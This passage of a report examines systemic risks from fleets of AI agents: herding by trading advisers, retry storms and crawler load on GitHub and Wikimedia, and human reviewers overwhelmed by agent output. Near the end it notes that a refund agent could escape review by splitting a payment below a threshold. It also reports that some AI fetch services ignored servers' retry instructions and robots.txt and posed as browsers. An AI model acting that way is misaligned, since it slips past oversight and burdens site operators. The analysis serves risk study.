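Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers would have deepened the 40% fall in early 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, the market's lowest point would have been about 1.5 points higher, because the advisers sold early and bought back before the crisis ended.

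These results come from one independent researcher's model, in which the advisers follow rules and are not language models. The model represents other investors only as a general capacity to absorb trades, so nobody buys from the advisers at a bargain price or sells ahead of them. The finding that selling rules matter more than providers seems plausible because it held when Kohli varied many of his assumptions, but the percentages are rough.

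Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many firms depend on any single model. Kohli's tests support this as protection against a fault in one provider's model, but not against selling rules that react to the same market. A regulator who wants protection from both would need to change which models firms use and the selling rules.

### Do language models herd?

Ross and colleagues found similar behaviour while Anand and colleagues found disagreement, partly because they measured different things. Suppose two models each buy a share 60% of the time after good news and 40% of the time after bad news. Their average orders rise and fall together, so they would be very alike by Ross and colleagues' method. But if 30 copies of either model read the same good news, about 18 would buy and 12 would not, which Anand and colleagues would record as disagreement.

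In a large fleet, copies of a model can move a price together even when some buy and others sell. If 10,000 agents each buy with a probability of 60% and otherwise sell, they place about 2,000 more buy orders than sell orders. If each were equally likely to buy or sell, the difference would typically be about 100.

The tasks differed too. The traders in the simulated market received an estimate of the share's value, so only one direction of trade was right. In the middle range of the fund experiment, the right choice depended on the other investors, and the instructions gave the copies no way to predict them. The evidence suggests that language models act alike when their information points clearly in one direction, even if that information is false, and split when it supports more than one answer. If so, they may act most alike during a panic, when most of the news is bad. No experiment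 has tested this directly.

Kohli's model can't show whether language models herd, because he assumed the similarity of their opinions. None of the three studies gave human investors the same task, so they don't show that language models herd more than people do. Kohli cites earlier research in which language models' forecasts relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. Traders who do this would be more likely to buy rising assets and sell falling ones, which can start a feedback loop.

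### Warnings from the Bank of England

Regulators are preparing for this kind of trading before much of it exists. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Anand and colleagues report that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets, but that category includes much more than agents that decide for themselves what to trade.

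In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether growing use of AI models could harm financial stability. In October 2025 he told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk, along with closer links between key parts of the market such as government-bond trading. If the Bank became concerned, he said, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

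The same committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected the charge and said the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drift from the original ones. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, on simulations to learn which features of agents cause herding.

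Breeden raised two possible safeguards. Developers could build public-policy goals into the agents' objectives, and authorities could have a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The first safeguard would be hard to achieve voluntarily. An agent that held back from selling during a fall would protect the market but might lose money for its client, who could move to a firm whose agent sold at once.

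The effect of an off switch depends on which traders it stops. In the simulated market with accurate information, the language models were buying and pulling the price back towards its true value, so switching off only the AI agents would have removed those buyers. In the market with misleading comments, switching them off would have helped. Officials may not know within minutes which case they face. Pausing all traders avoids this problem, and so does capping the volume that agents can trade, though a cap slows a rush without ending it.

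Supervisors would also need to know how much agents are trading. Anand and colleagues want firms to report which types of AI they use. Kohli suggests that investment platforms add up their clients' trades and share only the total, with a little random noise added to protect privacy. In his simulations, an index based on that total and on public prices explained about 56% of the variation in later AI-driven falls, while the providers' market shares explained essentially none.

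### What carries over to other agents

Outside markets too, automatic rules that react to the same number can be more dangerous than shared opinions, and varying the rules may help more than varying the models. In the hospital appointments example, each patient's agent might have a different waiting time at which it starts booking early, so that one specialist's absence would trigger only a few bookings.

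Running agents on different models does not protect against false information that reaches all of them. For example, a false recall notice in the retailer's records could mislead refund agents whichever model they ran on. But when the fault is in one provider's model, that provider's share of the agents limits the damage, as it did in Kohli's test.

Markets have a common price, which combines the effects of thousands of trades in one number that everyone can see. Most other settings have no equivalent, so wrong refunds at a hundred retailers would appear in a hundred separate sets of accounts. Traders can also profit by correcting a price that is too low, while nobody profits from finding another firm's mistaken refund. But without a common price, an error at one retailer is much less likely to cause errors at the next, so a chain reaction needs some other connection, such as a shared supplier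 or messages between agents.

Markets also produce fast, standard data, which let researchers reconstruct the flash crash. Companies usually keep their agents' records private and in different formats, so an investigator might need months to learn whether failures at several firms had the same cause.

Trading passes through a few exchanges, and each can halt its own trading for every participant at once. The closest equivalent for other agents is a model provider, which could cut off every agent that uses the models it hosts. This would stop a faulty fleet, but also agents doing useful work elsewhere. It would not stop agents that use a copy of a model running on a company's own machines.

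Markets have a supervisor with rules written for automated trading, such as the US Market Access Rule. Exchanges can also cancel trades at extreme prices, as they did after the flash crash. No equivalent body could cancel wrong refunds or false bookings across many firms, so each firm would have to find and reverse its own errors.

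## Services overloaded by bots, crawlers and agents

Agents at different firms can disrupt one another through a service they all use, such as a bank's payment system or a website that hosts code. A service can handle only so many requests a second, and too many at once will slow it down or stop it for everybody, including people, even if every request is correct. Lookups matter as much as actions, because a request that changes nothing still takes up the service's time.

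### Why a busy service slows down suddenly

Consider a service that handles requests one at a time, at an average rate of 100 a second, while new requests arrive at random moments. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time each request takes, including its wait, is

time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in requests per second. With 50 arrivals a second, a request takes 0.02 seconds. With 90 it takes 0.1 seconds, and with 99 it takes a full second. The last 10% of growth therefore makes the service ten times slower, although users may have noticed nothing while demand rose from 50 to 90. A service with plenty of idle time quickly catches up after a busy moment, but one with 1% of its capacity to spare takes a long time to do so.

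A service slows down when it loses capacity, just as it does when demand rises. If 90 requests arrive each second and capacity falls from 100 to 91, the average time per request also rises from 0.1 seconds to one second. On 6 August 2026, some of GitHub's systems were running close to their limits when a routine update briefly took part of them out of use. The rest could not handle the load, and the disruption lasted more than ten hours. GitHub reversed the update and found that its contents had not caused the problem (GitHub, 2026).

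A queue grows for as long as requests arrive faster than the service can handle them. If a service can handle 100 requests a second and 110 arrive, 600 are waiting after a minute, and a new one waits about six seconds. If arrivals then fall to 90 a second, the queue takes another minute to clear. Real services use many machines and handle requests of very different sizes, so the exact times differ, but nearly all of them slow down steeply near full capacity. So do people who review agents' work, if cases reach them almost as fast as they can read them.

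### Retry storms

A program usually retries a request that fails. This helps if the fault is brief, but if the service is failing because it has too many requests, the retries make the overload worse. A retry storm is an overload caused by many clients repeating failed requests at the same time.

Retries multiply when a request passes through several programs. To pay a customer, the refund agent might call the retailer's payment program, which calls a server at the bank, which looks up the account in a database. Suppose the agent, the payment program and the bank's server each try four times before giving up. If the database is down, each of the agent's four attempts triggers four by the payment program, and each of those triggers four by the bank's server, so one refund sends the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

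Retries multiply requests much less when only some requests fail. If half of the database's replies fail at random, one refund leads to about two requests on average. If 90% fail, it leads to about ten. A retry rule that does no harm during a small fault can make a severe one far worse. *RetryGuard* (2025) models cloud applications and finds a similar jump, with retries staying rare while demand is below capacity and rising very sharply once demand exceeds it.

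*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that a retry storm can also outlast the surge that started it. Suppose clients normally send 80 requests a second to a service that can handle 100. Each client waits one second for an answer and tries up to four times in all. If a brief surge leaves more than 100 requests in the queue, each attempt times out before its answer arrives, but the service keeps working through requests nobody is waiting for. Retries turn the 80 requests a second into 320, and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends. To clear it, engineers have to cut new requests below 25 a second, a quarter of the service's capacity, and then let traffic return slowly. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. Such failures are rare overall, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), but surprisingly common among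 widely reported cloud outages.

GitHub had a retry storm on 17 August 2026, during an outage that lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) traces the start to a new peak in traffic, which one data centre could not handle. Errors then triggered a bug in VS Code, a popular code editor. When VS Code failed to get an access token for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, it could send several new requests and get stuck repeating them. Requests to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000, according to Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code*. Engineers blocked some requests and let traffic back one location at a time. The token service recovered about four and a half hours after most of GitHub's other services.

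### Copies that arrive together

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive at random moments, but copies of an agent often do the same thing at the same time. The refund fleet settles about 12 refunds a second, so at one lookup per refund it normally uses about 12% of an order database that can handle 100 requests a second. If an update restarts all 10,000 copies at once and each immediately looks up its next case, the last copy waits 100 seconds. If copies give up after five seconds, about 500 get an answer and the other 9,500 ask again at the same moment.

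A random delay prevents this. If each copy waits a random time between zero and 200 seconds before its first lookup, about 50 requests arrive each second and each takes about 0.02 seconds. The average copy starts 100 seconds late, which hardly matters for refunds. A trading firm might not accept that delay, because its competitors would trade first.

Engineers also make programs wait longer after each failure. If the database is down for ten minutes and every copy retries once a second, the fleet sends it six million requests. If each copy instead waits one second, then two, then four, and keeps doubling, the fleet sends 100,000. Doubling alone would bring the copies back at the same moments, so engineers usually add a random amount to each wait. They also cap the wait, because a copy that kept doubling its wait throughout the ten minutes would not try again until about seven minutes after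 the database recovered.

These measures work only if the client detects the failure. On 5 May 2026 GitHub's systems hit an internal limit while adding machines to run customers' automated jobs. The software had a rule for slowing down, but the error's code did not trigger it, and about 13.5% of jobs that requested a standard machine in the affected region failed (GitHub, 2026). After the August outage GitHub also began to use retry budgets, which cap how many retries a program may send. If a budget limits retries to a tenth of the number of original requests, a retry storm can add at most 10% to the load.

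A server can also tell clients how long to wait before retrying, with a standard Retry-After message, but clients do not have to comply. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI services that fetch web pages for users obey this message. They asked the services questions about pages on the researchers' own servers, made the servers return errors, and counted the requests that followed. None of the services waited as instructed.

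After a temporary server error, OpenAI's service sent between three and eight requests for one question, while Anthropic's sent one and did not retry. The service from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sent five to seven, several of them at the same time, but it also sent a median of six when nothing was wrong. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, xAI's service followed between 57 and 77 redirects. These were individual questions to test sites, so they did not overload anything. But if a popular website began to fail, OpenAI's requests to it could rise to between three and eight times their usual number when the site was least able to handle them.

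### What crawlers cost Wikimedia and open-source projects

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them, for example to build a search engine or train an AI model. The best evidence of automated requests straining a public service comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and hosts Wikimedia Commons, a collection of 144 million images, videos and other files.

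In April 2025, Wikimedia Foundation staff reported that the bandwidth used to download multimedia files had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting images for AI models (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). They also reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so a page view by a bot produced about three and a half times as much of this traffic as one by a person.

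The difference comes from which pages people and crawlers open. The Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, so when thousands of people read the same article, almost all of them get a nearby copy. Crawlers also open articles that nobody has read for a long time, which have to come from the main data centre.

Crawlers can also use up the spare capacity that a service keeps for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had 2.8 million views in a day, which the Wikimedia Foundation could handle. But many people also watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 presidential debate. Network traffic doubled, and a few of the Foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. People caused this surge, but Mueller and her colleagues argue that the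 Foundation could normally have absorbed it, and that growing downloads by bots had left less spare capacity.

To identify bots, the Foundation checked which requests ran JavaScript, the program code inside web pages, as a browser would. Bots that run it would pass this test, so the 65% is a minimum. Identifying bots became harder later that year, when visits from apparent humans surged in May and June, many of them from Brazil. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the Foundation updated its detection systems and concluded that much of the increase came from bots built to look like people.

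The Foundation has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells heavy users access through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that Petrillo and Müller recommend in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. One Wikipedia editor objected that the Foundation had offered no bulk download of Commons files for more than a decade, so even a considerate company had to make many separate requests to collect the images. One of the Foundation's three authors replied that bots also scrape content the Foundation offers in bulk, because their operators prefer tools that work on any website. A bulk download would probably remove only part of the load.

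Open-source software projects face the same problem with far less money. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many of them struggling with aggressive AI crawlers. The founder of SourceHut, a site where programmers share code, has also written about the problem. Crawling puts an especially heavy load on code sites because they can produce a page for every past version of every file, and hardly anybody has requested most of those pages before. Techdirt notes that companies can sue, but that this is impractical for small projects. The evidence is mostly the maintainers' own accounts, so it shows the kind of harm better than its size.

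### What network operators count

Crawlers are only some of the programs AI companies send to websites. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build a search index, programs that fetch a page when a user asks a question, and browsing agents, which operate a website step by step. Only the last two act for a particular person. The largest counts of automated traffic come from companies that protect websites or deliver their pages, and these counts mostly do not separate the four types.

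Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, compares the main figures and warns that they measure different things. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a third count, by the security firm Human Security, and is the only one of these sources to give a separate result for agents.

| Company | What it counted | Result | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | All requests to its customers, including those from one program to another | 51% automated in 2024, above 53% in 2025 | Protection from bots |
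| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages only | 57.5% automated in June 2026 | Page delivery, and tools to block or charge bots |
| Human Security | Activity by or for AI systems | Nearly tripled in 2025, with agents a tiny share | Protection from bots and fraud |

Each company would probably sell more if its customers worried more about bots. That is a reason to check what the figures include, though they may still be accurate. A browser opening a web page may send one request for the page and 49 for its images and other parts, while a simple bot requests only the page. If people and bots each opened 100 pages, bots would make half of the page requests but only about 2% of all requests.

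Bots' share of traffic can also rise because human traffic falls, even if bot traffic does not grow. Wikipedia's human page views were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). If people and bots had each started with half of the views, that fall alone would have raised the bots' share to about 52%.

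Fetches made in response to users' questions increased more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, according to figures cited by Chen and colleagues. They also cite an estimate by the network company Fastly that such fetches made up about a fifth of its AI bot traffic by the middle of that year. But in June 2026, crawlers collecting training data made 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified, and crawlers with several purposes made more than 36%, leaving less than 12% for all others.

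Browsing agents are harder to count because they can use the same browsers as people and the same programming interfaces as older bots, and simple scripts can pose as agents, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that unsolicited visitors to the researchers' own websites between January and May 2026 included search crawlers, AI crawlers and security scanners, but none clearly matched the browsing agents the researchers had studied. Few people had a reason to send an agent to a research site, so this is weak evidence about shops or booking sites.

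### Coding agents and GitHub

GitHub is the clearest 2026 case of agents straining a service while doing what their users wanted. It attributes its rapid traffic growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic software development. Commits rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion a month by August. If GitHub's *Octoverse* report counts commits the same way, the site now receives about as many every ten or eleven days as it did in all of 2025.

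Each commit can also start automatic tests, which download the code and run it on GitHub's machines. The service that does this completed between four and eight times as many runs in August as at the start of the year. In October 2025 GitHub planned to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for 30 times its size, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

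Three of GitHub's five incidents in August were capacity failures. On 26 August, for example, a burst of activity at a busy time of day overloaded a database that was already near its limit. GitHub had no circuit breaker to reduce the incoming work automatically, so engineers set limits by hand, at first slightly too high.

GitHub's explanation is plausible, but the company has not published how many commits come from agents. It also sells coding agents, so it benefits if they look popular, and rapid growth is a more flattering explanation for outages than poor maintenance. Most of the nine incidents it reported in May had other causes, such as a faulty network setting and an automatic review that suspended an account GitHub's own software needed.

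AI services are also failing more often. The network-measurement company Ookla counted days on which US users reported problems with a leading AI service at more than ten times the normal rate. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. User reports don't identify the cause, which could be agents' requests, a faulty update or something else. Whatever the cause, if the retailer's model provider fails, every copy of the refund agent stops, and they may all try to reconnect at once.

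### Attack, indifferent collection and excess demand

A service may be overloaded because an attacker wants to break it or steal from it, because a company is collecting its data with little concern for the load on the site, or because it has more legitimate requests than it can handle, as GitHub did. These cases can look much the same from the server, but they need different remedies. Blocking is right for an attacker. A company collecting data might accept a bulk download or a paid connection, and if it doesn't, the site can demand more work for each visit, such as a small calculation. Blocking legitimate users turns away the people the service exists to help, so its operator needs more capacity or a way to spread the requests out.

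An operator often has to act before it knows whether an overload comes from legitimate demand, a bug or an attack, and these causes can occur together. During GitHub's August outage, legitimate demand peaked, a bug in a legitimate program multiplied the requests, and what Techzine calls "scraping attacks" on GitHub's download servers slowed the recovery. In June, GitHub had ended another incident by blocking a suspicious pattern of traffic. Some of the addresses involved serve both automated workflows and people who are not signed in, so GitHub (2026) is considering routing the two separately.

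Site owners can also find it hard to judge the intentions behind a crawl. Petrillo and Müller say that several teams at one large company may each collect the same data without knowing about the others. A site owner who saw four identical crawls from the company might reasonably suspect an attack.

### Who pays for an agent's visit

Some agent traffic replaces visits by people and can put less load on a website. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request per question. Those services and xAI's also stored the page for between about 30 minutes and a day or more, and used it to answer other users. If 100 people ask about the same article within that time, the site may receive one request instead of 100 visits.

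The site may still lose money. Suppose each visit costs a newspaper a tenth of a cent to serve and earns one cent from advertising, so 100 readers bring in 90 cents after costs. If an AI service fetches the page once and answers all 100 readers itself, the newspaper's servers do 99% less work, but the newspaper loses the 90 cents it needed to pay the journalist. A payment from the AI company would help, but more servers would not. If the newspaper charged for each fetch, the price would have to account for all 100 readers.

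Some evidence suggests that such visits are disappearing. Chowdhury cites a study of US adults' Google searches in March 2025, in which people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that never led to many clicks.

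Cloudflare also compares the number of pages a company's crawlers request with the number of visitors the company sends back. For Google the ratio is about five to one. For Anthropic it was about 286,000 to one in January 2025 and below 2,000 to one in July 2026, while for OpenAI it was in the high hundreds. Cloudflare may overstate the imbalance, because visits that start in a phone app often do not show where they came from. The ratio also includes crawling for training, which was never likely to send visitors back, so it is a poor measure of how much an agent burdens a site when it answers one person's question.

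Whether heavier use is harmful also depends on how the service earns its money. GitHub can charge customers who use more of it, and it has used the new demand to justify a large expansion. Outages did harm while it lacked that capacity, but its users wanted most of the extra commits. Wikipedia is free and relies on readers who become donors or editors. It pays to serve each request and may also lose the reader.

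Agents can make more visits than people would. Someone buying a kettle might look at three shops, while their agent could check 300 in the same time. Each shop gains a chance to sell, but 297 of them get a visit they would not otherwise have had. If a shop's site was already at 90% of capacity, even a small increase in such visits could make it much slower for people.

### How far the evidence on crawlers applies to agents

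The queue formula applies to agents as well as crawlers, because a server takes the same time to answer a request whoever sent it. Agents, like crawlers, are also hard to identify. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's service presented itself as an ordinary browser, and neither it nor OpenAI's service obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what automated visitors may read. OpenAI argues that the file may not apply when a person has asked for the page.

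Wikimedia's figure of 65% is high because crawlers open pages that nobody else reads, so it does not apply to agents. An agent answering questions about today's news would mostly want pages that Wikimedia already caches near its readers. Agents may put more load on sites in another way, because they can also change things. A site can store a page and show it to a thousand visitors, but it has to process each booking, payment or commit separately.

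Crawlers and agents also differ in how easily their operators can avoid busy times. A crawler's operator can usually wait until three in the morning to collect old articles, and a few large companies run many of the crawlers, so a site owner may be able to ask them to crawl at quiet times. Agents act for many more users, most of whom want an answer immediately, so their requests are likely to peak when people's do, as GitHub's traffic does. If concert tickets go on sale at nine o'clock and 50,000 people have each told an agent to buy two, no agent can wait until ten without failing its user.

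## Human review when agents outpace reviewers

Reviewers can fall behind agents just as servers can. Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve 1% of the refund fleet's actions, and each approval takes two minutes. The fleet takes a million actions a day, so staff have to review 10,000. That takes about 333 hours, or the full working day of about 42 people. If the fleet grows tenfold, the retailer needs about 420 reviewers.

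Those 42 people would be busy for 99% of their day, so a queue would build up whenever refunds arrived slightly faster than usual. The fleet also runs at night, so unless the retailer pays for evening and night shifts, a refund that needs approval at 6 p.m. waits until morning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems fail.

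### Ten thousand false alarms a day

The retailer also has to choose which refunds people review. Suppose an automatic checker reads every refund and alerts a person if something looks wrong. It catches every error and wrongly flags only 1% of correct refunds. Nearly a million refunds a day are correct, so the checker raises about 10,000 false alarms. The fleet makes ten errors on an average day, so only about one alert in 1,000 points to an actual error.

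In general, the share of alerts that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the agent's error rate, s is the share of errors the checker catches, and f is the share of correct actions it wrongly flags. When real alerts are this rare, the share is roughly ps/f, so a more reliable agent makes each alert less likely to be real. If the refund agent erred once in a million refunds instead of once in 100,000, only one alert in 10,000 would be real, and the reviewers would have as much work as before. For half of the alerts to be real, the checker could wrongly flag only about one correct refund in 100,000.

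If errors are scattered, reviewing all these alerts is a poor use of money. At $30 an hour, 333 hours of review cost about $10,000 a day and prevent ten errors that the repair staff could have fixed for $200. The work is also hard to do well. A reviewer who handles 240 alerts a day sees a real error about once every four days, and one who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

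If errors are bunched, every alert is false for 999 days. On the thousandth day, 10,000 real errors arrive along with the usual 10,000 false alarms. Half of the alerts are now real, but the reviewers have spent nearly three years dismissing alerts, and they have time to check only half of all the alerts that day. A manager who counted the alerts would do better. The checker normally raises about 417 an hour, and if false alarms are independent, that number rarely varies by more than 60. If it rises above 800, the likely cause is a shared fault, even if nobody has opened an alert. Counting works only if the checker can detect that the payments are wrong, and a checker with the same blind spots as the agent may not.

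### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of overloaded reviewers come from software companies, which record who reviewed each change. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

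The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this rise came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

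For reviewers, the total matters more than its cause. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by relying on automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
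| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests also about tripled, the number without human review rose roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add. But AI-written changes don't seem to need less discussion, since they drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

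Review also slowed for the changes that people examined properly. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it sent fewer changes through this kind of review.

Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations with notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human reviewer, a share that has not changed since early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for much of it.

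The share of changes that had a reviewer was much lower for the most heavily automated group, which the analysis calls "fleet operators". Among the group's projects active throughout, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 40%. Half of this group's changes already had no reviewer before coding agents were common, so agents explain only part of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that about two thirds came from people who did not own the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, whereas He and colleagues found that AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in human review. Both results can be true, because open-source agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks, while He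 and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author.

### Fewer reviews without more reverts

He and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that less human review did little harm. As review declined, developers later undid a slightly smaller share of merged changes. AI-written changes were merged as often as other changes by the same author. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than more mistakes.

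If human reviewers had been stopping many bad changes, reverts should have risen when people stopped reviewing. Perhaps much of the old review was a formality, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. In either case, requiring a person to approve every change would give a company little protection.

The merge rate only weakly supports this view. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat", but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. They also point out that the rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, because lenient reviewers approve more pull requests.

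The revert rate is better evidence, but it doesn't measure the total number of reverts. The researchers estimate that in April 2026, AI use had raised the number of pull requests per developer 1.8-fold and the number of reverts 1.4-fold, so a smaller share of changes was reverted even as the total grew. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but it is unclear from the data whether these repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

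Reverts also count only faults that somebody has noticed. The fault in Knight Capital's router stayed hidden for seven years, and CrowdStrike's for five months. Most of the company's AI-written code was less than a year old when the study ended, so it could still contain similar faults that nothing had triggered yet. The study therefore suggests that a sudden drop in average quality is unlikely, but it provides little evidence about the most severe failures.

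The result is most useful for work that resembles programming, where automatic tests catch many errors and a developer can undo a bad change. The retailer could reasonably use the result to justify dropping routine approval of actions it can reverse, such as issuing store credit, but the result is a much weaker reason to stop checking payments to bank accounts.

### Vulnerability reports at curl

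At curl, a small team of security experts reviewed reports of possible vulnerabilities sent in by strangers. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, but some of the seven people on its security team may have only three hours a week for it. Each report occupies three or four of them for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total.

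In 2019, curl began paying a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that about 15% of the first 477 reports described one, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many of the new reports were AI-written accounts of problems that did not exist. In one week that December, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne, the website it used to collect them, and confirmed none. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. By then about one report in 20 was real, which is still 50 times the share among the refund checker's alerts.

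Stenberg suspected that the money attracted the bad reports. This cannot be the whole explanation, because comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful increase. Reports did become less frequent in February. In March, curl returned to HackerOne without the bounty. Reports then came in at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them were now real (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The improvement may have come from ending the bounty, better AI tools or both, since the two changes came so close together.

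Better reports did not reduce the workload. By May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and he was spending almost all his time on them. On one public holiday, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, 18 arrived within 24 hours. At 1.5 to 12 hours each, they would take 27 to 216 hours of work. The team had usually dismissed the worst junk within minutes, but a detailed, plausible report takes hours to assess, and a correct one also needs a fix and a public notice.

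Ignoring AI-written reports would also mean missing serious flaws. A researcher at Anthropic used the company's automated scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl for a long time. In November 2026, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from the same scanner. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Whether this was a good batch depends on the purpose of the review, because 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem but only 11% identified a vulnerability.

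### Users who approve too quickly

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, write that people stop reading these requests carefully after enough of them. Their company, Cursor, sells a coding agent, and they offer no measurements of this approval fatigue. The closest measured evidence is the rise in silent approvals that He and colleagues found, but those came from coworkers reviewing finished code, not from users interrupted at work. Anthropic estimated that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of agents' tool calls, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone looked.

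Cursor uses a second, smaller model to review risky commands before they run. If the model blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can often find a safer way without asking the user. Gomes and McPeak report that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. That figure is not directly comparable with the 4%, because the model reviews only the small share of actions that other rules haven't already cleared.

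They tested the model on 6,122 labelled actions from their own staff's work, and on invented cases such as an agent reading passwords. They ran the same case repeatedly and treated mixed verdicts as a sign that the instructions were unclear. But they have not published how often the model lets a dangerous action through. Fewer interruptions are an improvement only if that rate stays low, and users who no longer see requests are unlikely to notice if it rises.

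### Choosing what people review

The retailer can require approval for only the refunds that could do the most harm. If one refund in 1,000 exceeds $1,000, four people can check them all. Curl made a similar change on 26 October 2026. People now post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and the security team handles only serious ones in private. More than 90% of past submissions were below the serious level. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly sooner.

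Sorting by risk misses faults that cause harm through many small actions. A misread account-number format would mostly affect refunds well below $1,000. An agent could also escape review without any bad intent by paying a $3,000 refund in four parts.

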